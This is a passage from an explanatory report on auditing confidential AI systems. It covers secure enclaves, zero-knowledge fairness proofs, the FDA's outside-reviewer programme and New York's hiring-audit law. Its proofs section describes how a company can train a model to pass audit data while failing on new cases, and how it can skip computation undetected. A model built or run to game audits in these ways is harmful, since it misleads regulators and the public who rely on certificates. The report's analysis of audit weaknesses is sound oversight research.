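3. The chip calculates a hash of the program, which is a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the program at all. It signs the hash, and this signed statement is called an attestation.
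4. The company and the examiner each check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program they have both inspected. If the hashes differ, they stop.
5. The company sends the model and the examiner sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The program runs the tests and releases only the result that both sides agreed to release, with an attestation that ties it to this model and these tests.
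7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys, so nobody can read what was in its memory.

The cloud company that owns the computer would need help from the chip's manufacturer, or a flaw in the chip, to spy on this. The inspection in step 4 matters just as much, because a sealed chip does not stop a program from sending the test questions to the company.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU.

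Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The same type of processor without an enclave cost $2.61, so the enclave roughly doubled the price, and the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the total overhead to about five times.

They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version got 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU. It scored about the same outside the enclave, so the enclave wasn't distorting the test, but an examiner would have been certifying a somewhat worse model than the one on sale. The design lets an enclave attest that a compressed model came from a particular full-sized one, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike.

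The design is most useful to the public after the audit, when the company can also serve its customers from an enclave that loads only a model whose hash matches that of the audited model. Each customer then receives an attestation that the answer came from the model that got the published score. This would largely prevent a company from testing one version and selling another.

By 2026, examiners could use enclaves with GPUs. Trask and colleagues report a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, that was designed to hide the questions from Google and the weights from the examiners. The examiners were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon,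 Wagh and colleagues, describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but that trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology data, so neither side had a real secret to lose. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the Gemini test as the first in which both sides had real secrets to lose. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes the software, and most of the people who wrote up the test work for it or for Google.

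Both sides had secret code as well as secret data, which complicated the inspection in step 4. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its code while the software checked that the hidden parts used only functions from an approved public list, none of which can send data out. But Gemini relied on Google's private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so nobody outside Google could check all of the code. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation.

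The examiners therefore still had to trust Google quite a lot, the very company they were hiding the questions from. The set-up probably protected the questions against a careless employee or a forgotten log file, which may be the more likely way for them to leak. It was less convincing as protection against deliberate cheating by Google.

Computing overhead no longer seems to be the main difficulty. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 5%, a figure from the chip's manufacturer, Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. However, the model ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, which they leave for later work.

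Enclaves also have security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues mention several published attacks, including some that deduce secrets from side effects of the chip's operation and others that give it false information about where data sits in memory. Running the same audit on chips from two manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make a leak more likely, because an attacker would need to break only one chip.

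A more basic limitation is that an enclave runs only programs that both sides have approved. This works for a fixed list of questions, but an examiner who wants to investigate a strange answer must first ask the company to approve a new program, which shows the company what the examiner is looking for.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Examiners can also check a secret system without a special chip. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that technical tools could often do more for accountability than publishing source code. One example was software that selects taxpayers for an audit, where publishing the rule would help people evade tax. The paper proposed combining two cryptographic tools. A commitment fixes a secret in advance without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals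 nothing else. With both, a tax agency could prove that it chose its rule beforehand and applied the same rule to everyone, while keeping the rule secret.

The same tools can support a fairness certificate. Suppose a lender's software must approve men and women at rates that differ by no more than five percentage points. This gap is called the statistical parity difference:

|P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)| ≤ 0.05

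The lender starts by joining its model's weights to a long random number, hashing the result and publishing the hash as a commitment. The lender can't later produce a different model with the same hash, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

The examiner now sends the lender records of 500 men and 500 women. The lender privately runs its model on them and approves 310 men (62%) and 290 women (58%), a gap of four points. It then sends the examiner a proof of this statement: "I have a model that matches the published commitment, and on these 1,000 records its approval rates for men and women differ by no more than five points." The examiner learns that the statement is true, but does not learn the weights, the individual decisions or the exact size of the gap.

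In many zero-knowledge proof systems, the company records every arithmetic step, encodes the record as polynomials and commits to them. If every step is correct, certain equations between the polynomials hold at every point, so the examiner checks them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the examiner picks from *N* points, a false claim passes with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. With *d* at one million and *N* at 2¹²⁴, that is about 5 × 10⁻³², which is negligible. The company also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the values it discloses at the chosen point reveal nothing about the model.

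The examiner can then sign the commitment as a certificate. The lender can attach a second proof to each loan decision, showing that the model in the signed commitment made it.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the examiner, but in this basic version the lender sees all 1,000 test records. The examiner therefore needs the right to share the records and can't safely reuse them.

### How large a model can a proof cover?

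Until recently, such proofs worked only for tiny models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe one earlier system that took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters, and estimate that another would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, for one with 62,000. FairZK proved the fairness of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

The method calculates an upper limit on the approval gap between two groups from the model's weights and a few statistics about the groups, such as how far their average incomes differ. It doesn't run the model on individual records, so the company never sees them. But the limit can be higher than the true gap, so a fair model might fail. The method was tested on fairly simple networks that give yes-or-no answers.

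Language models are much bigger, and each answer takes many steps. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with seven billion parameters, and calls such proofs impractical for production. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The whole run cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the results of 3,000 tests of this length would cost about $192 and take one GPU a little over three days.

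Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg calculates that for a closed model, proofs of this type would give away the weights after about 20,000 uses, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent system from Anthropic, does hide the weights. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at around 111 tokens a second on one GPU, but has a shorter limit of 1,024 tokens at a time. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the normal processing time for the same text. That is a lot of extra computation for every customer's question, but it is practical for an audit.

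### What a proof leaves open

The proof in the lending example covers only 1,000 particular records. If the lender knows them beforehand, it can build a model that treats those people fairly and everyone else badly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of cheating with training data designed to produce a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked and the proof was true, but it was useless as evidence of how the model would perform on other cases. The paper judges six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, three of them because they seemed to rely on public test data.

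The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before it sees the test data, as the lender did, and to use fresh data for every audit. Fresh data can still be unrepresentative, and a proof can't fix that any more than an ordinary test can. Companies can also manipulate the training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends proofs to the training process, so that a company can prove which data it trained on, but the method doesn't detect whether that data was tampered with beforehand.

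A proof also cannot show whether five points of statistical parity was the right thing to measure. Suppose 350 of the 500 men and 350 of the 500 women would have repaid their loans. The lender's 310 approved men might include 300 of those who would repay, while its 290 approved women include only 230. Among applicants who would repay, men would then have an 86% chance of a loan and women a 66% chance. The model would pass the statistical parity test but fail another common test, equal opportunity, with a gap of 20 points.

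In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) objected more broadly that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so even a carefully designed program can produce discriminatory results. If women earn less because employers underpay them, a lender can apply one fixed rule to everyone and still turn more women away. This objection seems right, and it limits the value of proving that everyone faced the same rule. A proof about outcomes is more useful, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as fair.

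Finally, a company may commit to one model but use another. Attaching a proof to every decision would solve this if customers checked the proofs. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) instead proposes auditing the company's real decisions. Each customer's software gives the auditor a commitment to the customer's query, so the company can't alter its records before the audit. This also helps with unrepresentative data, because the test cases come from real customers.

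Rounding also complicates proofs for language models, because it can vary between machines. Sable and FlashProve therefore both replace the model with a version that computes in whole numbers and always gives the same answer. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If the company serves the original to its customers, the proof covers a similar model rather than the one they use.

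Song's system tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations that the real model performed. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song replies that realistic cheating, such as swapping in a cheaper model, would affect far more than half. The system is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

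### Choosing a method

| Method | What stays secret | Whom one must still trust | Cost | Readiness for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever the contract lists, if people keep their word | The examiner with the company's secrets, and the company with the test questions | Legal fees and negotiating time | In use |
| Secure room or supervised remote access | Code and weights; the company can usually see the tests | The company, to show the real system | Staff time, and travel for on-site work | In use, though flexible and secure remote access is still hard to build |
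| Trusted execution environment | Both the model and the tests | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever wrote any code that the other side can't inspect | Under 5% slowdown on a GPU by Nvidia's figure; about 48 times the GPU price in the 2025 prototype | Tested on a small commercial model; not yet on models that need many GPUs |
| Commitment and zero-knowledge proof | The model, but usually not the test data | The mathematics and the proving software, and the examiner to choose good data | 343 seconds for a 47-million-parameter fairness proof; roughly 70 to 90 times normal processing time for a large language model | Demonstrated on a whole-number version of a 400-billion-parameter model |

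A good contract and a secure room would be enough to examine a program like COMPAS without leaks. Its formula is small, and an examiner could check it in a few weeks with a copy of the state's records. Better cryptography would not have helped Wisconsin much, because nobody had completed the study.

Enclaves and proofs are worth the extra trouble when one party won't accept a promise. A government might want to test a foreign company's model with classified questions. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly useful to government bodies and in cybersecurity. A lender might want to convince the public without asking people to trust an auditor it had paid. Both methods require somebody to write the test as a program beforehand, so neither can replace staff interviews or a search of incident records. For those, the examiner still has to sign an agreement and visit the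 company.

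## What does the FDA's use of outside reviewers show?

Since 1996, private organisations have reviewed medical devices for the FDA, and in US law these devices include diagnostic software. The reviewers examine manufacturers' confidential files and recommend whether the FDA should allow a device to be sold, so their work provides a long record of one form of confidential review. Few manufacturers use them, and the FDA reserves the review of several of the main kinds of medical AI for its own staff.

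### From pilot to permanent programme

Most new medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. Miller, Blanks and Yagi (2023), in *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, put the number of clearances at about 3,000 a year, or 99% of the devices the FDA authorises.

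Many of those files concern simple products such as blood-pressure cuffs. On 1 August 1996 the FDA began a pilot programme in which outside reviewers could do the first review of the lowest-risk devices that still needed a 510(k), and of 30 types of moderate-risk device. Congress made the programme permanent and expanded it in November 1997. A 2012 law required the FDA to publish its criteria for accrediting reviewers, and a 2017 law required it to explain which devices those reviewers could handle. The current rules are in the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* (2024). The programme is meant to free FDA staff for riskier and more complex devices, and to give manufacturers of simpler ones a quicker decision.

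### One file, from manufacturer to decision

Suppose a company has designed an electronic stethoscope. This moderate-risk product is on the FDA's *List of Devices for Third Party Review*, so the company may send its file to an accredited reviewer instead of the FDA. The company chooses the reviewer and pays it directly. According to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*, the company owes the agency no fee.

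The reviewer first checks that it has the right expertise and that the company hasn't already submitted the same file to another reviewer. If it has never reviewed a stethoscope, it must first consult the FDA. A product specialist then compares the stethoscope with its predicate, and someone else who took no part in that work checks the result. If the file lacks something, such as a test of the electronics, the reviewer asks the company for it and records the exchange.

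The reviewer sends the FDA the company's whole submission, along with a memo and a recommendation. The reviewer must explain the reasoning in the memo, because the FDA considers it insufficient just to call a section of the file adequate. The law gives the agency 30 calendar days to decide. The FDA can pause this period to ask for more information, but it sends its questions to the company through the reviewer. The FDA then makes the decision, and the reviewer tells the company.

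An outside review for the FDA is a fairly small piece of work. In *510(k) Third-Party Review Program*, a filing with the government's budget office, the FDA estimates that each review takes about 40 hours. Brundage and colleagues expect even their most basic audit of a frontier AI company to take weeks.

### The rules for reviewers

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Outside reviewers can't handle the highest class, which includes pacemakers. For a device that stays permanently in the body or keeps a patient alive, a reviewer must first give the FDA a detailed public-health reason for allowing outside review. The FDA may also exclude devices that use novel technology, need expertise from several fields, or depend on information the agency can't share because another company owns it. Evidence of a safety problem can end a device's eligibility. The FDA made duodenoscopes, which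 doctors use to look into the small intestine, ineligible after problems with cleaning them between patients. About half of all 510(k) submissions are eligible for outside review.

By law, a reviewer can't belong to a device manufacturer, supplier or vendor, have any financial or organisational tie to one, or design, make, promote or sell devices itself. It must also publish a yearly statement on how well it and its staff have followed the rules on financial conflicts of interest.

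The company under review still pays the reviewer's fee, and the FDA's guidance tries to limit this conflict of interest. Reviewers shouldn't help prepare the submissions they review, promise clearance in their advertising, or assign a review to anyone who worked for the manufacturer in the past twelve months. They should have policies for detecting and reporting manufacturers that shop around for the most lenient reviewer. The FDA can inspect the payment arrangements, and if one manufacturer supplies a large share of a reviewer's income, the agency will consider limiting that manufacturer's choice of reviewer. If a company has already submitted a device to the FDA and failed to get it cleared, the law bars it from taking the same device to an outside reviewer.

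These are good rules, though much of the guidance is only a recommendation, and the FDA doesn't define a "significant share" of income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA itself hired an outside organisation to review more than a hundred requests for emergency authorisation of diagnostic tests. Such rules were less necessary under this arrangement because the reviewer was working for the FDA and had less reason to please the manufacturers.

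Federal law protects trade secrets more strongly in FDA reviews than in a typical AI audit, where the company relies on a contract. A reviewer that discloses a trade secret without the owner's written consent breaks federal law, as does one that takes a bribe or submits a misleading report. Reviewers can still talk to the regulator, and the FDA expects them to pass on any complaint, including one from a whistleblower, that suggests a device may be unsafe.

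At least one person from each organisation must attend FDA training before it reviews anything. The FDA's *Training Curriculum for Third-Party Reviewers* lasts about 24 hours. It includes courses on dental devices, X-ray systems and ultrasound. Both courses listed under software are about cybersecurity, and there is no course on AI.

Accreditation lasts three years. The FDA plans to assess each reviewer at least once in that time and to conduct inspections when it has the resources. It can suspend or withdraw accreditation after giving notice and offering an informal hearing. It took such action against Accelerated Device Approval Services in August 2021. Miller and colleagues report that the firm had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer and misled a client about its communications with the FDA. The sanction worked, but the rule requiring a second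 person to check every review evidently depended on the firm's honesty.

### What happened to the files

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers October 2022 to March 2026. The US government's fiscal year begins in October, so the report includes only the first half of fiscal 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (first half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
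| Submissions with a final outcome | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| Reviewer recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| FDA cleared the device | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 |
| FDA found it not equivalent | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or other | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| FDA requests for more information | 19 | 19 | 19 | 7 |
| Average days with the reviewer before FDA review | 102 | 96 | 74 | 83 |
| Average days of FDA review | 31 | 29 | 41 | 17 |
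| Average days from start to decision | 158 | 149 | 141 | 106 |
| FDA decisions made within 30 days | 87% | 84% | 71% | 90% |

The reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 completed cases. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because a reviewer normally works with the manufacturer until the faults are fixed, and the figures leave out any manufacturers that couldn't fix them and gave up before the FDA saw the file. The record is still a concern because the applicant pays the reviewer.

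The FDA cleared 203 of the 233 devices and refused nine, about 4% of the 212 cases in which it reached a decision on equivalence. The other 21 submissions mostly ended in withdrawal, and some of those might have become refusals. So the FDA's final decision isn't a formality, and if the reviewers' verdict had been final, the nine refused devices would presumably have been cleared.

It is harder to tell how often the FDA repeats a reviewer's work, because the quarterly report doesn't count re-reviews. The closest figure is the number of requests for more information, about one for every four completed submissions. A request means the FDA wasn't satisfied with the file, but the problem may be one missing document. The agency could also redo an entire analysis without requesting anything.

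Miller and colleagues describe re-review as frequent and point to a growing backlog. The share of outside-reviewed files awaiting a final decision was zero for fiscal 2018 to 2020, 8% for 2021 and 30% for 2022. Part of that rise may only reflect timing, since recent files are the most likely to be unfinished. In the FDA's latest figures, 35% of the fiscal 2026 files were still pending, but only one file from fiscal 2024 was. The pandemic had also given the agency a great deal of other work. The FDA promised in 2017 to eliminate routine re-review and renewed the promise in 2022, which suggests that the problem was real and that the first promise hadn't solved it.

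The 2026 averages are also too favorable because they don't yet include slow cases. Five of the pending files had already passed the 30-day limit. Counting those five as late lowers the share decided on time from 90% to about 76%.

### Why so few manufacturers use it

Outside reviewers handled 9.3% of 510(k) submissions in 2008 and 2.4% in 2020. In fiscal 2025 they handled 67, about 2% of the roughly 3,000 that the FDA clears each year, or 4% to 5% of the eligible ones. They were busier in the first half of fiscal 2026, and at that pace they would handle 86 by the end of the year. That would be the highest total in the four years covered, but still a very small share.

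Outside review was supposed to be faster, but it saves little time. Submissions that went through an outside reviewer in fiscal 2025 took an average of 141 days in total. MedTech Dive, citing the investment bank BTIG, put the average for all 510(k) clearances at about 156 days in the first half of 2026. Outside reviewers also get the simpler devices, which should take less time to review. On those figures, a manufacturer saves about two weeks at best, and it risks having to pay for more work if the FDA questions the review. A draft agreement between the FDA and industry would reduce the target for the average 510(k) decision from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032. If the FDA meets that target, manufacturers will have even less reason to use an outside reviewer.

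Companies may not save much in fees either. When Miller and colleagues wrote, the FDA charged $19,870 for a 510(k), or $4,967 for a small business. A private reviewer has to cover its own costs and make a profit, so a small company may find the FDA cheaper.

Low use also makes the service worse. Of the nine accredited organisations in the FDA's report, two handled 244 of the 255 submissions accepted since October 2022, leaving 11 for the other seven over three and a half years. A reviewer with so little work can't easily keep specialists or learn what the FDA expects. Its reviews are therefore more likely to need repeating, which discourages more manufacturers. The FDA gave the budget office an estimate of 126 submissions a year, nearly twice the number it was getting.

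Miller and colleagues, who favour expanding the programme, suggest breaking this cycle by making outside review compulsory in some cases. The FDA could send a fixed share of certain devices to outside reviewers, or divert files to them automatically when its own queue grew too long. This would give reviewers steady work, and if the agency assigned the files, manufacturers couldn't choose the most lenient reviewer. But it would also send more files to organisations whose work even Miller and colleagues say has often been poor, so I would want the quality to improve first.

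### How much medical AI does it cover?

The FDA gives each kind of device a three-letter product code, which determines whether outsiders may review it. According to the FDA's *Product Classification* database, accredited reviewers may review general software for processing radiology images (LLZ) but not software that does the same sort of job automatically with AI (QIH), although both fall under the same regulation. The FDA also bars outside review of machine-learning software that sorts scans by urgency (QFM) and software that detects and diagnoses suspected cancers (QDQ).

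These exclusions matter because most medical AI is in radiology. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024, and 77% were radiology products. They nevertheless found that 437 (48%) were eligible for outside review, presumably because many AI products carry older, general codes such as LLZ. The list of eligible heart devices also includes programmable diagnostic computers, electrocardiographs and software that recommends fluid treatment, categories that don't depend on whether a product uses AI. If a manufacturer adds AI to a familiar device, the FDA advises the reviewer to consult the agency early, and the agency may decide that the product is ineligible.

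The FDA doesn't publish the number of AI devices cleared through outside review, and its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list doesn't show who reviewed each product, but other figures give a rough upper limit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,357 AI devices up to early December 2025, about 450 more than Windecker and colleagues had found 15 months earlier, or around 360 a year. Outside reviewers handled 67 submissions of every kind in fiscal 2025, so even if all of them had involved AI, they would have made up less than a fifth of that yearly number. The true share is probably far smaller.

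A lack of specialists doesn't fully explain this. Medtech Insight's *Latest Notified Body Designated Under the EU's MDR Is A Software Specialist* describes Scarlet, one of the nine accredited organisations, as a certifier of medical software under EU law. Scarlet completed fewer than five FDA reviews in each of the years covered.

### What an equivalence review leaves out

In a 510(k) review, the reviewer checks whether the new device has the same intended use as its predicate and works in the same way. If it works differently, the manufacturer has to show that the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness, and the FDA usually wants performance data. Clinical testing isn't compulsory. Because each new device only has to resemble the one before it, a series of small changes can also produce a device very different from the original. Windecker and colleagues note that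 even a voluntarily recalled device can serve as a predicate.

A reasonable defence of the procedure is that most new devices are modest variations on old ones. Miller and colleagues cite a study of the decade to 2017 in which the most serious kind of recall affected 0.8% of 510(k) devices, compared with 5.2% of devices that went through the FDA's most demanding procedure. But the most demanding procedure is for the most dangerous devices, so the comparison can't show that equivalence reviews are good at finding faults.

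For fairness, the main weakness of the equivalence test is that it compares a new program with a predicate but sets no maximum difference between groups, unlike the four-fifths rule for hiring. If a predicate detects 92% of strokes in patients under 65 but only 80% in older patients, a competitor's program with the same gap could be substantially equivalent to it, so biases can carry over from a predicate to its successors.

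There is little public evidence about patient groups. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices, but only 145 of those studies reported results by sex, and 117 by age. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found that patients' demographic characteristics were reported for 4.5% and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. Both papers relied on public documents. The FDA may see more in the confidential files, but that is little help to a hospital choosing a product for its own patients.

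Windecker and colleagues found a published clinical study for 30% of the 43 recalled AI devices and 57% of the others. The missing studies may not be the cause of the recalls, because the recalled group also contained far more products with physical parts, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI.

### Appraising companies instead of products

Software changes faster than physical medical devices, and in 2017 the FDA began a pilot to test whether it could assess software companies instead of reviewing each product in the usual way. Nine companies took part in the Software Precertification programme, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the small non-profit Tidepool. The FDA proposed to appraise each company's record and working practices in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that passed could have sold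 lower-risk software after a shortened review or no review, and would have monitored how the software performed in use.

The scheme would have suited companies that update their products every few weeks. But a well-run company can still make a bad product, and a company can easily describe a good safety culture in a document, even though such a culture is hard to measure. In 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority for the scheme and how it would protect patients.

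The FDA had to run the pilot under existing law, which still required the usual review of individual devices. The pilot therefore never tested the most important question, which was whether products from approved companies would be safe without a full review. When the FDA closed the pilot in September 2022, it concluded that a new approach of this kind would need legislation.

### Private assurance laboratories

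Writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, two federal officials and people from the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test health AI on records from varied groups of patients and publish the results, including any differences between groups. This would supply much of what a 510(k) review leaves out, but it would also require access to a great many patients' records, with the privacy risk that concerned Ford and Price.

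Critics asked who would run the laboratories. The obvious candidates were large academic hospitals, which have the records and the experts, but some also develop AI or have commercial partnerships with companies that do. Google and Microsoft were among the coalition's early members. In 2024 several Republican members of the House of Representatives warned that established companies could end up judging their smaller competitors. Start-ups also worried about the cost of testing. Another objection was that a good result in a national laboratory doesn't guarantee good performance in a particular hospital, where the patients and equipment may differ.

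The coalition replied that its membership included many start-ups, and in October 2024 it published draft rules that would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard than the rule in the FDA's 510(k) programme, which bars any organisation that designs or sells devices from reviewing them. A hospital that sold its own diagnostic AI would be ineligible to review devices under that rule. But a rule this strict could exclude many of the institutions with the best data.

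In 2025 the coalition put more effort into guidance for hospitals, some of it with the Joint Commission, which accredits them. The Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from the group. By the end of the year, the laboratories still had no official role in deciding which devices could go on sale.

### What would work for other AI systems?

Accreditation would transfer fairly easily to AI certification, and AI schemes should copy the FDA's practice of publishing what each active reviewer recommended and what happened next. Because the FDA does this, anyone can see that its reviewers never recommended a refusal. A register of AI certifiers could publish the same information for hiring software. It should also count the clients who withdrew before a verdict, whom the FDA's figures omit.

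The nine refusals suggest that it is also valuable for a public agency to make the final decision, but this takes staff time and expertise. If the agency repeats every review, the outside reviewer saves it no work, and if it only skims the memo, it may miss a bad review. Fully re-examining a random sample might be a better use of its staff, provided that reviewers can't predict which files it will choose. The agency also needs enough expertise to recognise a poor review, and for frontier AI that would mean competing with the companies for the same specialists.

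Legal protection for secrets would carry over to AI certification with little change. A law could forbid certifiers from disclosing a company's code or weights while guaranteeing their right to report dangers to the regulator. This would be better than leaving each certifier to negotiate both points with its client.

The review itself is much harder to transfer to AI. Device reviewers can use nearly 1,500 technical standards that the FDA recognises, and the agency accredits laboratories to run some of the tests. An examiner can measure electrical safety in a way that other examiners accept. No comparable set of standards exists for deciding whether a frontier model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, so two competent certifiers could reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule.

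AI systems also usually lack a suitable predicate for comparison. Comparing a new hiring program with an old one could preserve the old one's discrimination. With a frontier model, the worry is often about what it can do that its predecessor couldn't, which a finding of equivalence would not address.

The FDA's timetable also works best for fairly stable products. An average of 141 days is tolerable for a stethoscope that will stay on sale for years. In that time, a frontier company may have replaced its model or changed its safeguards several times. Even the FDA's code for AI image processing excludes software that keeps learning after release.

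## What have fairness audits of private algorithms found?

Published fairness audits of private algorithms mostly report reassuring results, but many are too narrow or use data too poor for the results to mean much. Most of the public evidence concerns software that screens job applicants, because New York City makes some employers publish audits of it. The fullest record of a confidential fairness review comes from Meta, which agreed in 2022 to let an outside reviewer check how it delivers housing advertisements.

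### The impact ratio

Hiring audits usually report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 42 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination above 0.80 or none below it.

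The tool selected only 42 people from group B, so chance could have moved the ratio a good deal. Statisticians usually estimate the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error here is

√[(1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.21)/42] ≈ 0.145.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying 0.70 by about 1.33, gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.93. The auditor can't tell from these data whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. The data suggest that the tool selects group B less often than group A, because the whole interval is below 1. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.64 to 0.77, and the auditor could say with some confidence that the tool fell short of 0.80.

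### Why fairness measures conflict

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing whether the tool chose the right people. To find out how often the tool wrongly rejects good applicants from each group, the auditor needs data on how well each applicant would have done the job. An employer has that data only for the people it hired. Error rates are easier to check for a program like COMPAS, because police records show which released defendants were arrested again, although an arrest doesn't prove a crime.

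Even perfect outcome data would not settle whether a tool is fair, because a tool generally can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People the program labels high-risk | 500 | 250 |
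| Labelled people who do reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Share of reoffenders the program catches | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, and the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in the first group who would not reoffend is three times as likely to get the label. ProPublica and Northpointe argued over roughly this problem. ProPublica compared how often black and white defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk, while Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both.

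Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the conflict follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* is the share of labelled people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders the program misses, then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly labels must be

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*).

If *p* differs between two groups while *v* and *m* are the same, the result must also differ, unless the program makes no false accusations. Better software can reduce the errors, but somebody still has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and a certificate that only calls a system "fair" doesn't show which kind they chose.

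### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor of a tool that selects people must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio, by sex, by race and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

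The median is an odd cutoff because employers often interview only the top few applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of women to men is 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men and six are women, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.43, which the audit wouldn't show.

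The auditor does not have to look at age, disability or pregnancy, or check whether the tool predicts who will be good at the job. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

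The bigger gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it is exempt and doesn't have to tell anyone.

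### How many employers complied?

Few employers published audit reports or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13.

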